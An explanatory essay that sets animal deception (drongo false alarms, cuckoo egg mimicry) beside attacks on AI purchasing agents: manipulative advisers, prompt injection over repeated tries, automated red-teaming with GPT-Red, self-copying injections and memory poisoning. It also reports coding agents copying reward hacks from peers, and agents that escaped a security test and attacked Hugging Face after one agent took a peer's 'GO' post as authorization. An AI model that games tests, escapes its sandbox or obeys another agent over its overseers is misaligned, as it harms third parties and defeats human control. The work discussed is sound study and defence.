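The fork-tailed drongo, whose egg signatures protect it from the African cuckoo, also deceives other animals. In the Kalahari Desert, drongos follow meerkats and birds called pied babblers for hours. They give true alarms when a predator approaches, so the animals they follow can spend less time on watch and more time feeding. But when one of these animals finds a large piece of food, a drongo may give a false alarm and take the food when the animal flees.

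*Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird* (Flower, Gribble and Ridley, 2014) reports on 64 individually recognizable drongos. Stolen food made up 23 percent of their diet by weight. Each drongo had between 9 and 32 alarm calls, 17 on average. The researchers recorded 51 kinds of call in false alarms, 45 of which imitated other species.

The researchers first played alarms to 20 babblers that were handling food. The babblers took longer to resume feeding after a drongo's imitation of another bird's alarm than after an alarm call specific to drongos. Imitations of the babblers' own alarm delayed feeding no longer than imitations of a starling's alarm.

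In a second experiment, 22 babblers heard three alarms at 20-minute intervals. The babblers resumed feeding sooner after the third alarm than after the first if all three were the same, but responded for as long as before if the third was different. This happened whether the call changed from a drongo's to a starling's or the reverse, so the novelty of the call mattered as well as its type.

Wild drongos take advantage of this. When a drongo tried again to rob the same target (151 cases), it changed its call about three quarters of the time. It was more likely to change after a failed attempt, and a changed call then succeeded more often than a repeated one. The last two differences were barely statistically significant, so their size is uncertain, but the babblers' responses in the playback experiment are consistent with them.

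### Why listeners keep responding

An animal can benefit from fleeing when it hears an alarm call, even if it knows that most of the caller's alarms are false. Suppose a babbler loses 1 unit of food by fleeing and the equivalent of 100 units if a predator catches it. If the alarm is true with probability q, a babbler that stays loses 100 × q units on average, so fleeing is better whenever q is above 1 percent.

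Suppose also that the babbler starts with a belief equivalent to having heard ten alarms, nine of them true. After n further alarms, all false, its estimate is

q = 9 / (10 + n)

The estimate reaches 1 percent only when n is 890, so the babbler should flee at about 890 false alarms in a row before it starts ignoring them.

Drongos tend to call when a listener has something valuable to drop. If the babbler loses 10 units to each false alarm instead of 1, it should stop responding once q falls to 10 percent, which happens after 80 false alarms. The drongo can prevent this by occasionally giving a true alarm. If the loss is only 1 unit, one true alarm for every 98 false ones is enough to keep the babbler fleeing.

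Real babblers responded less after only two repetitions. But they could hide for a shorter time instead of having to either flee or ignore the call. They may also give recent calls more weight. If each alarm moves the estimated chance that a call is true a tenth of the way toward what happened, 43 false alarms in a row bring it from 90 percent to below 1 percent.

The drongo's many calls help it most if listeners judge each kind of call separately. A babbler that did this for 17 calls could be fooled about 15,000 times before it had learned to ignore them all. If it instead kept a single estimate for the drongo, whatever the call, it could be fooled no more than 890 times and would still respond to real starlings. Flower and colleagues suggest that animals able to recognize individual callers could defend themselves this way, and that selection might then favor deceivers that disguise who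 they are.

### Two kinds of evidence at Wicken Fen

Reed warblers get information about cuckoos from their neighbors' alarms and from what they see at their own nests. Thorogood and Davies (2016), in *Combining personal with social information facilitates host defences*, tested how the warblers combine the two. The study took place at Wicken Fen in 2013 and 2014, when cuckoos parasitized about 5 percent of nests.

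The researchers showed each of 82 pairs of warblers two wooden birds, at least two hours apart, one at the pair's own nest and one on a neighbor's territory, where a loudspeaker played reed warbler alarm calls to attract the pair. Each wooden bird was either a cuckoo or a harmless parrot, which gave four combinations. The researchers then drew 40 brown spots on one of the pair's eggs and checked the nest three days later.

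Only warbler pairs that had seen a cuckoo in both places rejected significantly more eggs than pairs that had seen two parrots. All the pairs had heard alarms from next door, so the difference depended on what they found when they went to look, not on the calls alone.

In a second experiment, with 32 pairs, those that saw a cuckoo twice at their own nest rejected fewer eggs than those that saw one there and one at a neighbor's. Seeing any two cuckoos was therefore not enough. Sightings at the two nests provide different information. A bird at the pair's own nest might be a hawk, which cuckoos resemble, or a cuckoo that leaves without laying. A cuckoo at the neighbor's shows that one is active nearby, but not that it has found the pair's own nest.

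Under the threshold rule, two weak pieces of evidence can together justify an action that neither justifies alone. With the losses from Lindholm's example, a warbler should reject an egg when the odds that it is a cuckoo's are above 1 / 2.7, or about 0.37. Suppose the egg's appearance is uninformative and each sighting multiplies the odds by 4. At 5 percent parasitism, the odds start at 1 to 19.

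| Evidence | Odds at 5% parasitism | Odds at 20% parasitism |
|---|---|---|
| No cuckoo seen | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Cuckoo in one place | 0.21 | 1.0 |
| Cuckoo in both places | 0.84 | 4.0 |

At 5 percent, the warbler should reject only after both sightings, while at 20 percent one is enough. This fits the earlier observations at Wicken Fen, where warblers rejected more often after seeing a cuckoo at the nest when cuckoos were common, but not when they were rare.

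The multiplication is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. If a hawk flew past both nests, both sightings come from the same mistake. A purchasing agent that receives a complaint about a seller can look for a different kind of evidence, such as a payment account that doesn't match the seller's registered name. A second agent that has read the same complaint adds much less evidence.

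### Alarms that attract the enemy

A warning can also harm whoever gives it. In *Host alarm calls attract the unwanted attention* (2019), Marton, Fülöp and colleagues played great reed warbler alarm calls and, for comparison, dove calls from a loudspeaker. A female cuckoo approached in 5 of 16 trials with alarm calls and in none of 16 with dove calls. Male cuckoos approached in 7 trials with alarm calls and 1 with dove calls.

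Only one of the 16 nests that the researchers filmed from a drone was visible, so a calling warbler may give a cuckoo information it could not easily get by looking. Warblers that called at human visitors were also more likely to have a cuckoo egg in the nest. Their calls may have helped cuckoos find the nests, but Marton and colleagues point out that a visit from a cuckoo could instead have made the warblers more alert.

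Alarms can still be worthwhile. Thorogood and Davies report that at the riskiest sites in Wicken Fen, mobbing cuckoos reduced the chance of parasitism to about a quarter. Mobbing may drive the cuckoo away, and it alerts neighbors, which are then more likely to reject her eggs. Whether a warning helps the caller depends on who else hears it and what they can do in response.

### How language models treat advisers

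AI agents increasingly get advice from other agents, and some of those agents work for someone else. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested whether six models could tell good advisers from bad ones. In separate tasks, a model had to choose the best of four listings for the same item while avoiding a real scam, find a safe download among websites, or choose the code change that fixed a security flaw. The adviser was another model that knew the correct answer and had secret instructions to help or mislead.

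Without an adviser, the models solved about 71 percent of the tasks. Misleading advice lowered this by about 41 percentage points, and good advice raised it by about 20. With only 24 tasks, the results for individual models are rough, but all six did worse with misleading advice.

The models could recognize bad advice when asked to assess it. On a scale from −1 to 1, their average rating was −0.47 for actions recommended by misleading advisers and 0.54 for those recommended by helpful ones. They had apparently followed advice without making this assessment.

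Robinson and colleagues therefore built a program, which they call a vigilance harness, that forces the assessment. In three separate queries, the model extracts the recommended action from the advice, rates that action, and independently chooses an action of its own. The last two queries leave out the adviser's message. The program keeps a trust score for the adviser, which starts at 0.5 and rises or falls with the ratings. If the recommended action differs from the model's own choice, the program follows the adviser only when the trust score is higher than the model's estimated skill at the task.

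They compared the harness with a sentence in the prompt warning that the advice might be manipulative. Combining their average changes gives these approximate success rates:

| Safeguard | Misleading adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning in the prompt | 49% | 76% |
| Harness | 67% | 74% |

Robinson and colleagues describe the harness as largely keeping the benefit of good advice. On these averages, though, it keeps only about 3 of the 20 percentage points, and the model does almost as well with no adviser at all. The formula helps explain why. For a first recommendation with a positive rating v, the trust score becomes

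0.5 + 0.25 × v²

A model with an estimated skill of 0.7 therefore takes advice that contradicts its own choice only if v is above about 0.89. An adviser can build more trust over several steps, but two of the three tasks involved a single decision. The harness works well for resisting an unknown adviser, but it is a poor way to learn from an expert.

Knowing the adviser's motive should help. Robinson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which models accounted for others' incentives well in controlled settings but less well with realistic material such as online advertising. In *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues tested eight models as advisers. They gave the models a number between 0 and 1 and told them they would do best if a receiver's estimate of it was too high by an amount b.

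Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard economic theory of this situation in 1982. Suppose the number lies between 0 and 1, and a self-interested sender wants the receiver's guess to be 0.12 above the true number. If the receiver believed exact numbers, the sender would gain by inflating them. The sender can credibly tell the receiver only whether the number is below or above 0.26, and the receiver then guesses the middle of that range, 0.13 or 0.63. A sender whose number is exactly 0.26 wants a guess of 0.38, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to misreport the range.

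The models mostly reported the true number plus b instead of the ranges the theory predicts, so a receiver that knew b could subtract it and recover the truth. If a seller's agent exaggerates consistently, its reports would be easy to correct. But the newer reasoning models could often produce the theory's ranges when the researchers told them how many to use, so subtracting a known bias is unsafe if a seller tells its agent to be more strategic.

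### Copying what other agents do

Agents also learn from what their peers do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that wrote code in teams. Each problem came with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade code written just to pass the test, and an honest agent could report the fault instead. Most of the 17 experiments used the model GPT-5.6-luna.

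When these agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a cheat that the check had accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the code of six neighbors, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

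The cheater's claims had little influence. When it posted a message defending its method, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the message. A message from an honest teammate naming the faulty test and the rule reduced this to 18. But once the check had accepted the cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite such a warning. Even when a reviewer rejected the cheat, about a third of the agents that then saw it cheated anyway.

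Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may have taken the label as permission, or the cheat may have shown them the only kind of code that could pass. The second explanation would matter less in shopping, where honest purchases usually succeed, so the rates may not hold there. Models also differ. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

AI agents can be swayed by peers' claims that look like orders. Robinson and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models escaped from a security test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had turned a tool for installing software into a message board. One agent had reasoned that it should not attack the real company, but after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated the post as authorization and ran the code.

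Suppose the office's purchasing agents share a log of past orders, and one agent split a $400 purchase into two payments of $200 to avoid asking for approval. If the log lists both payments as successful, other agents may start splitting purchases too. Vaid recommends labeling work as accepted only after a check the agents can't see. The office could mark an order as successful only after checking that it followed the rules, and keep violations out of the log. Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected example stops the copying. A payment program that adds up all orders to the same seller would enforce the limit whether or not the copying stopped.

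### Noticing manipulation without understanding it

Some deceivers can predict a receiver better than the receiver can predict them. Game theorists describe this with levels of reasoning. A level-1 buyer, for example, considers what a seller might do. A level-2 seller considers what the level-1 buyer expects and can exploit that expectation. The buyer can't work out this strategy because it doesn't consider that a seller might think about its reasoning. Giving the buyer another level of reasoning helps only until it meets an opponent who reasons one level higher.

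*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) lets the weaker player notice that something is wrong by comparing its opponent's behavior with what it would expect from the kinds of opponent it can imagine. If the behavior fits none of them, the player stops relying on its beliefs and switches to a policy that threatens the opponent with a loss. In two simulated games, one where the players' interests were partly shared and one where they were directly opposed, this reduced exploitation and made the outcomes more equal.

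Suppose an office has placed 13 orders with a seller, and three went wrong. The agent considers only two kinds of seller, reliable and careless, and expects problems with either kind to be unrelated to price. If the three orders that went wrong were also the three most expensive, the chance of this happening by accident is 1 in 286. That is enough reason for the agent to stop and ask someone, even if it doesn't know that the seller was building up trust with small orders.

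Such a test also produces false alarms. If an agent checked 100 independent patterns at the same level, about 30 percent of honest sellers would show at least one by chance. An unusual pattern may also have an innocent cause, such as a new courier that handles only large parcels.

The threat to stop cooperating also has to matter to the deceiver. An opponent in a repeated game loses future gains if the other player stops cooperating, but a seller that plans to disappear after one large fraud has none to lose. Detecting an anomaly is therefore most useful to the purchasing agent before it pays.

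### Reputation when names are cheap

An agent that judges bidders only by what they write rewards those that write most persuasively. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai et al., 2026), AI bidders competed for contracts from a client agent that could see their statements but not their real abilities. When bidders were allowed to deceive, one model's win rate rose from 12 to 56 percent after it revised its strategy once, and its statements became more deceptive. With a record of which bidders had kept their promises, the client could have judged them by more than their statements.

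But a seller with a bad record can open a new account. A drongo that changes its call after a failed theft gets a similar fresh start. A bad reputation can't leave a cheat much less trusted than a stranger, because the cheat can return as a stranger whenever it likes.

Strangers are less trustworthy when fraudsters can open many accounts. Suppose 90 honest shops and 10 fraudsters join a marketplace in one month. If each opens one account, 10 percent of new accounts are fraudulent. If each fraudster instead opens 20, then 200 of the 290 new accounts are fraudulent, or 69 percent. The honest newcomers have done nothing differently, but a sensible buyer now has to be much more suspicious of them.

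The agent can reduce its losses by placing only small orders with new sellers. If it limits the first ten orders to $20 each, a fraudster who disappears with the first payment gains $20 instead of $200. But a patient fraudster can deliver ten small orders and then keep $200 for the eleventh, so the limit should rise slowly enough that a fraudster gains less by cheating than they spent earning the agent's trust. Honest new sellers also have to wait for larger orders.

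Fraudsters can also pose as their own customers and give themselves a good record, so the office should rely more on its own past orders than on public ratings. Digital signatures don't prevent a fraudster from starting again under a new name, because anyone can create a new key in seconds. Starting again is harder if the record is attached to something that takes time to replace, such as a company registration or a verified bank account.

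### Shared warning lists

Agents could help one another by keeping a shared list of fraudulent sellers. Vaid's results suggest that early warnings can be very effective. In one experiment, where the record had no labels, 61 of 80 agents copied a cheater when nobody objected. That number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two.

False warnings could exploit the same responsiveness. A seller that gets its competitors onto the list benefits as a drongo does when it scares a babbler away from its food. Suppose the list contains 15 real fraudsters and an attacker adds 60 honest shops, so that only 20 percent of the entries are correct. If a fraud costs the office $200 and giving up an honest offer costs $10, as in the earlier example, the agent still does better to refuse listed sellers, because refusing is worthwhile whenever the probability of fraud is above about 5 percent. The attacker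 could add almost 300 honest shops before the agent would do better to ignore the list.

The $10 figure also holds only if the office can find another good offer. If the attacker has listed every honest competitor, the agent's caution leads it to the attacker's machine.

Unlike the babbler in the calculation, the agent can check before it responds. The independent lookup from the earlier table of checks would clear most of the honest shops. The agent should therefore check a listed seller and refuse it if the check also finds a problem. It would then act on two kinds of evidence, as the reed warblers do.

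Agents should also be careful about passing warnings on. If 50 agents repeat one false report without checking it, the next agent sees 51 reports. Each report should name the original reporter and record whether anyone who repeated it had found independent evidence. Like the adult vervets, an agent could repeat a warning only after finding the danger for itself.

A complaint could also contain a prompt injection, so the list should accept only fixed fields, such as an account number, a date and a type of complaint.

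A public list has the same drawback as a warbler's alarm, because the enemy can use it too. A fraudster that finds its account on the list knows to open another. Keeping the list secret would delay this, but then honest sellers could not correct false entries. A compromise is to tell a seller what the complaint is and let it respond, without revealing which check led to the complaint.

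## Cuckoo finches and prinias: what happens when deceivers adapt

Fraudsters can respond to a warning list within days. Brood parasites and their hosts also adapt to each other, but over generations. Biologists have measured fifty years of these changes in the cuckoo finch and one of its hosts, the tawny-flanked prinia.

### Fifty years of eggs

The two birds breed in southern Zambia, where prinias throw out eggs that don't match their own signature. In *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system*, Dixit, Lund and colleagues (2023) compared photographs of 414 prinia eggs and 162 cuckoo finch eggs from 1970 to 2020. They scored the complexity of each egg's pattern by combining six measurements, such as the number of markings and how much they vary in size.

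Prinia eggs are more complex than cuckoo finch eggs, and a prinia is more likely to reject an egg that differs in complexity from her own. Greater complexity should therefore help cuckoo finch eggs resemble prinia eggs, and help prinia eggs stay different from the parasite's. Across the two species, complexity rose by about 0.5 percent a year. Eggs from 2012 to 2020 were about 16 percent more complex than eggs from 1970 to 2002.

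The mimicry did not detectably improve. A statistical classifier that used only complexity assigned 72 percent of the older eggs and 70 percent of the newer ones to the right species, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. The researchers also paired every prinia egg with every cuckoo finch egg from the same period, because cuckoo finches lay in prinia nests without regard to pattern. The average difference within pairs shrank by about 4 percent, which could easily be chance.

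The parasites could still have gained a little. Only 34 of the older eggs were cuckoo finches', and each classifier result is uncertain by eight or nine percentage points either way. The two species' rates of change did not differ significantly, but the central estimate was that prinia eggs gained complexity 0.4 percentage points a year more slowly than cuckoo finch eggs, which would mean the parasites are slowly catching up.

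The study is also correlational, so something other than the arms race could have changed both species' eggs. Dixit and colleagues consider predators and climate unlikely causes. The main predators at the site are snakes, which hunt mostly by smell and heat, and the prinias' enclosed nests hide the eggs from a distance. A warmer climate should have made the eggs less complex by favoring fewer markings, since markings absorb heat. Fading in the egg collection would, if anything, have made the old eggs look more complex than they were. The arms race is therefore the most likely explanation, although complexity did not rise steadily and the researchers can't rule out other influences on the shorter-term fluctuations.

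### Unequal stakes and rare enemies

In 1979, a year after their chapter on manipulation, Dawkins and Krebs published a general theory of such arms races. They asked which side should improve faster under selection. A fox that loses a race against a rabbit goes hungry, but a rabbit that loses dies, so selection for speed should be stronger in rabbits. They called this the life–dinner principle.

Whether a cuckoo or its host loses more depends on whether one counts the loss to the cuckoo embryo or to its mother. The embryo dies if the host throws out its egg, while a host that accepts the egg loses one brood and may breed again. But *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) reports that a female cuckoo lays about eight eggs a season, so one rejection takes only about an eighth of them.

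In addition, every cuckoo descends from an unbroken line of cuckoos that fooled their hosts, while many of a warbler's ancestors never met a cuckoo. Dawkins and Krebs argued that selection does little to improve defenses against such a rare enemy.

Suppose cuckoos parasitize 5 percent of nests, hosts reject half of the cuckoo eggs, and a correct rejection saves 2.5 of the host's four eggs. A host that rejects 60 percent saves only about 0.3 percent more eggs on average, because most nests contain no cuckoo egg. If all hosts made this change, cuckoos would raise a fifth fewer young. The change affects the cuckoos' success about 60 times as much as the hosts'.

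Defenses also do harm when there is no enemy, and Davies gives the figures behind the 19 percent threshold for reed warblers. Those that reject mimetic eggs pick the wrong egg 30 percent of the time. In a parasitized nest, a rejecting pair saves 1.75 of its own eggs on average, and an accepting pair saves none. In a nest without a cuckoo egg, the rejecting pair keeps about 3.6 eggs and the accepting pair keeps all 4. If cuckoos parasitize a share p of nests, rejecting is better when

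p × 1.75 > (1 − p) × 0.4

which requires p to be above about 19 percent. A defense can therefore stop improving while the enemy is still succeeding.

### Chase, standoff or lag

An arms race can continue indefinitely, with each side canceling the other's gains, as the Zambian eggs suggest. It can also reach a standoff, where neither side would benefit from changing further. Or the defense can lag because the host has not yet evolved a response that would benefit the host.

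Dunnocks, small European birds, lay plain turquoise eggs, but they accept the pale brown, densely spotted eggs that cuckoos lay in their nests. Biologists have disputed whether hosts like these need more time to evolve a defense or already do the best they can, two situations that can look the same.

Brown-headed cowbirds, which are North American brood parasites, provide good evidence that hosts' defenses can lag. Over the last two centuries, cowbirds spread and met many new hosts as people cleared forests for farming. Davies reports that grassland and scrub birds, which have lived with cowbirds for longer, reject more cowbird eggs than forest birds do. Among these long-standing hosts, species that lose more to a cowbird chick also reject more eggs, but the new hosts show no such pattern, as one would expect if selection had not had time to adjust their behavior.

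Other hosts may have reached an equilibrium with their parasites. Some have bills too small to remove a thick-shelled cowbird egg, so they must either accept it or desert the nest. Fugo Takasu and colleagues showed in a 1993 model that rejection can also limit its own spread. As more hosts reject cuckoo eggs, the cuckoo population shrinks, and parasitism can fall below the level at which rejection is worthwhile. The host population may then settle at a mix of rejecters and accepters.

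Even a host's most obvious failure to defend itself may be its best available policy. Reed warblers keep feeding a cuckoo chick after it has grown far larger than they are. Arnon Lotem pointed out in 1993 that learning to recognize their own chicks could make matters worse. Because the cuckoo chick is alone in the nest, a pair with a cuckoo in its first brood would learn the cuckoo's appearance and reject its own chicks from then on. A pair that accepts every chick does better. Davies concludes that both standoffs and lags occur in nature.

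In Hungary, the great reed warbler's defense against cuckoos changed little in almost 70 years. Zölei, Bán and Moskát (2015), in *No change in common cuckoo Cuculus canorus parasitism*, compared their own records with an earlier study from the same region. Cuckoos parasitized between 52 and 64 percent of nests, which is unusually high, and the warblers' rejection rate stayed between 34 and 39 percent.

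With so many cuckoos, one would expect the warblers to reject more eggs. They may be lagging, or they may be unable to reject more without losing too many of their own eggs. They rejected fewer cuckoo eggs when a nest contained several, which was common. A constant rejection rate doesn't show that neither side changed, because the rate would also have stayed constant if the eggs of both had changed at the same pace. Similarly, a company whose AI models fail equally often every year may have made no progress, or may have improved as fast as the attackers did.

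### Repeated attempts against AI agents

Developers describe a new model's tests in a document called a system card, which usually reports how well the model resists prompt injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives figures for two models that OpenAI described in October 2026. In a test of direct injection, where the attack comes from the user, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 percent of the conflicting instructions. For indirect injection, where the attack comes from a document, email or web page, a blog's analysis of the system card put the figure at 97.13 percent for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80 percent for GPT-6 Luna. The indirect figure is the relevant one for the purchasing agent, because the agent reads sellers' pages.

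Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection. Results from different developers' tests are hard to compare because the attacks and the agents' tasks differ.

If GPT-6 Sol resists 97.13 percent of indirect injections, about one in 35 succeeds. But an attacker can try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of n tries succeeds is

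1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1 percent, the probability that 100 tries all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the attacker has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Real tries are not independent, and this can make a large difference. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports on a test that the security company Gray Swan ran on a model from late 2025. The table compares the test results with two calculations that start from the same single-try success rate.

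| Tries | Measured | If all tries were independent | If 37% of situations were immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The last column assumes that no attack works in 37 percent of situations and that each try has a 7.5 percent chance of success in the rest. Other assumptions could fit three numbers equally well, but the slow growth suggests that the model was much easier to attack in some situations than in others. The average of 4.7 percent then describes neither kind of situation, because a patient attacker would almost certainly succeed in the vulnerable ones, while these attacks would never work in the others.

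Tests of the next model also suggest that an agent's vulnerability depends on where it works. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when the model operated a computer through a graphical interface. By the 200th try, the rate was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with additional safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 tries succeeded. An office might therefore gain more by giving its agent a narrow interface, such as a catalog with fixed fields, than by waiting for a slightly more resistant model.

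When attackers learn from their failures, each try also depends on the earlier ones, and this favors the attacker. In *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an attacking model that could revise its attack after each result succeeded more often than one that made the same number of separate attempts, especially when that number was large. More generally, attackers that adapt have broken most of the published defenses they were tested against, including many that had looked strong against fixed attacks.

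### Training attackers and defenders together

A developer can prepare for adaptive attackers by training one. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red, an OpenAI model, to find prompt injections. This is a form of red-teaming, which means attacking a system to discover its weaknesses. They trained GPT-Red alongside a varied group of defending models, so each side had to respond to the other's improvements.

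In each round, a program chose a task, a defending model and a place where hostile text might appear, such as one search result. GPT-Red could try attacks on the defender before submitting a final one. It earned a reward if the attack achieved its goal and followed the rules about what a realistic attacker could change. The defender earned a reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task, so a defender that refused everything would do badly, like a warbler that threw out all its eggs.

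Joint training removes the advantage attackers have as a rare enemy. In their archive search, Khodayari and colleagues found prompt injections on about one web page in 124,000, so a model trained only on ordinary pages would seldom be exposed to one. In joint training, developers can make attacks as common as they want. They can also generate new ones, which reduces the risk that the model only learns to recognize a fixed set.

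GPT-Red became a strong attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) compares it with human red-teamers in attacks on GPT-5.1, using tasks unlike those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84 percent of the scenarios, and the human red-teamers found one in 13 percent.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. One class of attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in wrongly refused requests, so the model does not seem to have become safer just by doing less.

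GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections. But GPT-Red had finished training before OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6, so this result doesn't show how the model would do against an attacker trained on GPT-5.6. Even at that failure rate, 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Wallace and colleagues expect stronger defenders to help them train stronger attackers, which will then help train stronger defenders. They describe the problem as far from solved. If this joint training continues, it will resemble the coevolution of prinias and cuckoo finches, except that a developer can run thousands of rounds before releasing either side, while prinias have to respond to parasites already in their nests.

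### Identical copies and private rehearsals

When many offices use the same model, their agents lack the protection that prinias get from their different egg signatures. An attack that works on one copy will probably work on other copies with the same tools and instructions, so an attacker can find it once and try it on millions of targets.

An attack can also spread from one agent to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that copied themselves (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). In simulations, agents that read such an injection put it into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations.

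Whether such an injection keeps spreading depends on how many new agents each affected agent infects. Suppose each one sends messages to five others. If 30 percent of those are vulnerable, each affected agent infects 1.5 more on average, and one initial case leads to about 58 new cases in the tenth round. If 15 percent are vulnerable, each infects only 0.75 on average, and the outbreak ends after about four cases in total. Halving the vulnerable share can therefore stop an outbreak rather than just halve its size.

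People who attack AI agents can also rehearse in private, which cuckoo finches can't do. A cuckoo finch can test an egg only by laying it, and loses the egg if the prinia rejects it. An attacker can build a copy of the agent, fail against it thousands of times, and use only the attack that works. The agent's operators see one attempt, so counting failures or blocking a sender after the third suspicious message doesn't help.

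OpenAI demonstrated such a rehearsal with an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red received a description of the system, practiced on a simulated version of the agent, and then attacked the real one. It achieved all three of its goals: it lowered the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and canceled another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the company that had built the agent.

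GPT-Red had better information than most attackers would, since the simulation closely matched the real system. An office can make attackers' rehearsals less accurate by keeping its agent's instructions and list of approved sellers private. But it should not depend on secrecy, because an attacker may guess the setup or learn it from a former employee. A spending limit in the payment program would protect the office even if the attacker knew the exact limit.

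### Fixed models and quick redesigns

The reed warblers at Wicken Fen changed their defenses as the risk changed, but a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses, normally stay fixed between releases. Suppose a developer releases a new model every 17 weeks and an attacker needs two weeks to find a working attack. The attack may then work for up to 15 weeks, even if it succeeds often, unless someone changes the program around the model.

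Fixed weights also prevent some manipulation, because the model learns nothing lasting from a hostile page, whereas a host that learned to recognize its chicks could learn the wrong lesson from one cuckoo. An agent loses this protection if it keeps notes between tasks. Cross reports that researchers have used indirect injection to plant false information in an agent's long-term memory, where it persisted after the original task. An office should therefore be able to inspect its agent's notes and restore an earlier version.

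The program around the model can change much faster than its weights. If the office notices a fraudulent payment, it can suspend the payment tool within minutes. This leaves the weakness in the model but gives the developer time to fix it.

Prinias have to wait for useful mutations, and some hosts may never have had the ones they needed, but developers can look for weaknesses on purpose. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used an automated attacker to find weaknesses in its browser agent so that it could fix them before criminals exploited them. Developers can also replace a design completely. CaMeL, for example, keeps the planning model from reading outside text at all. Evolution could hardly make such a change in one step, because each intermediate form of an animal has to survive.

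Redesigns can introduce new weaknesses. In May 2026 Microsoft disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents. According to Cross, prompt injections could run unauthorized code because of how the framework connected a model's output to its tools. A more resistant model might have stopped some of the injections, but the flaws were in the framework. Developers therefore have to retest the whole agent after a redesign, including parts unrelated to the new defense.

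A new release also doesn't help an office that doesn't install it. GPT-Red could find working attacks against OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5. An agent that still runs on one of these models is like a forest bird that has just met its first cowbird, except that a better defense already exists and the office can adopt it.

### Would a variety of agents be safer?

Since variety among females protects prinias, offices might be safer if they used different models. Suppose each model has an independent 20 percent chance of containing a serious weakness that an attacker knows about. If all offices use one model, there is a 20 percent chance that all of them are exposed. If they divide equally among four models, that chance falls to 0.16 percent, but the chance that at least a quarter are exposed rises from 20 to 59 percent.

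On average, 20 percent of offices are exposed either way, so variety doesn't reduce the average office's risk in this example. But it makes a disaster that affects every office much less likely. It could also keep a self-copying injection from spreading, by reducing the share of agents vulnerable to it.

Real models are less independent than this, because the same tricks often work on similar models. Variety may force attackers to search again for each model, but that protects little if an automated attacker can do the search with little effort. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red against a varied group of defenders so that it would learn to probe each model for its particular weaknesses, and it then succeeded against models that were not in its training.

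The 1/k calculation for egg types doesn't apply directly to attacks on the web, even if each attack works on only one model. An egg has one pattern and can match only one signature, but a single web page can contain attacks aimed at several models.

Variety also has drawbacks. In the Gray Swan test, some rivals of Claude Opus 4.5 had attack success rates as high as 92 percent, so an office that chose another model just for variety could have ended up much less safe. Developers and testers would also have to divide their work among models. If a fixed budget pays for 1,000 hours of testing, four models get 250 hours each, and testers may miss weaknesses they would have found by spending all the hours on one model.

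A single office can use variety by requiring two different models to approve each payment. Suppose each model misses 3 percent of frauds. If their mistakes were independent, only 0.09 percent of frauds would get past both. If the second model misses half of the frauds that the first one misses, 1.5 percent get past both, half the original rate. But if each model also wrongly blocks 2 percent of honest purchases, the pair may block almost 4 percent, and someone in the office has to review them.

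Varying what agents are allowed to do is easier than varying their models. One office might let its agent pay only sellers it has used before, while another sets a $50 limit. Both could use the most resistant model available, and an attack that worked in one office could still fail to get any money from the other.
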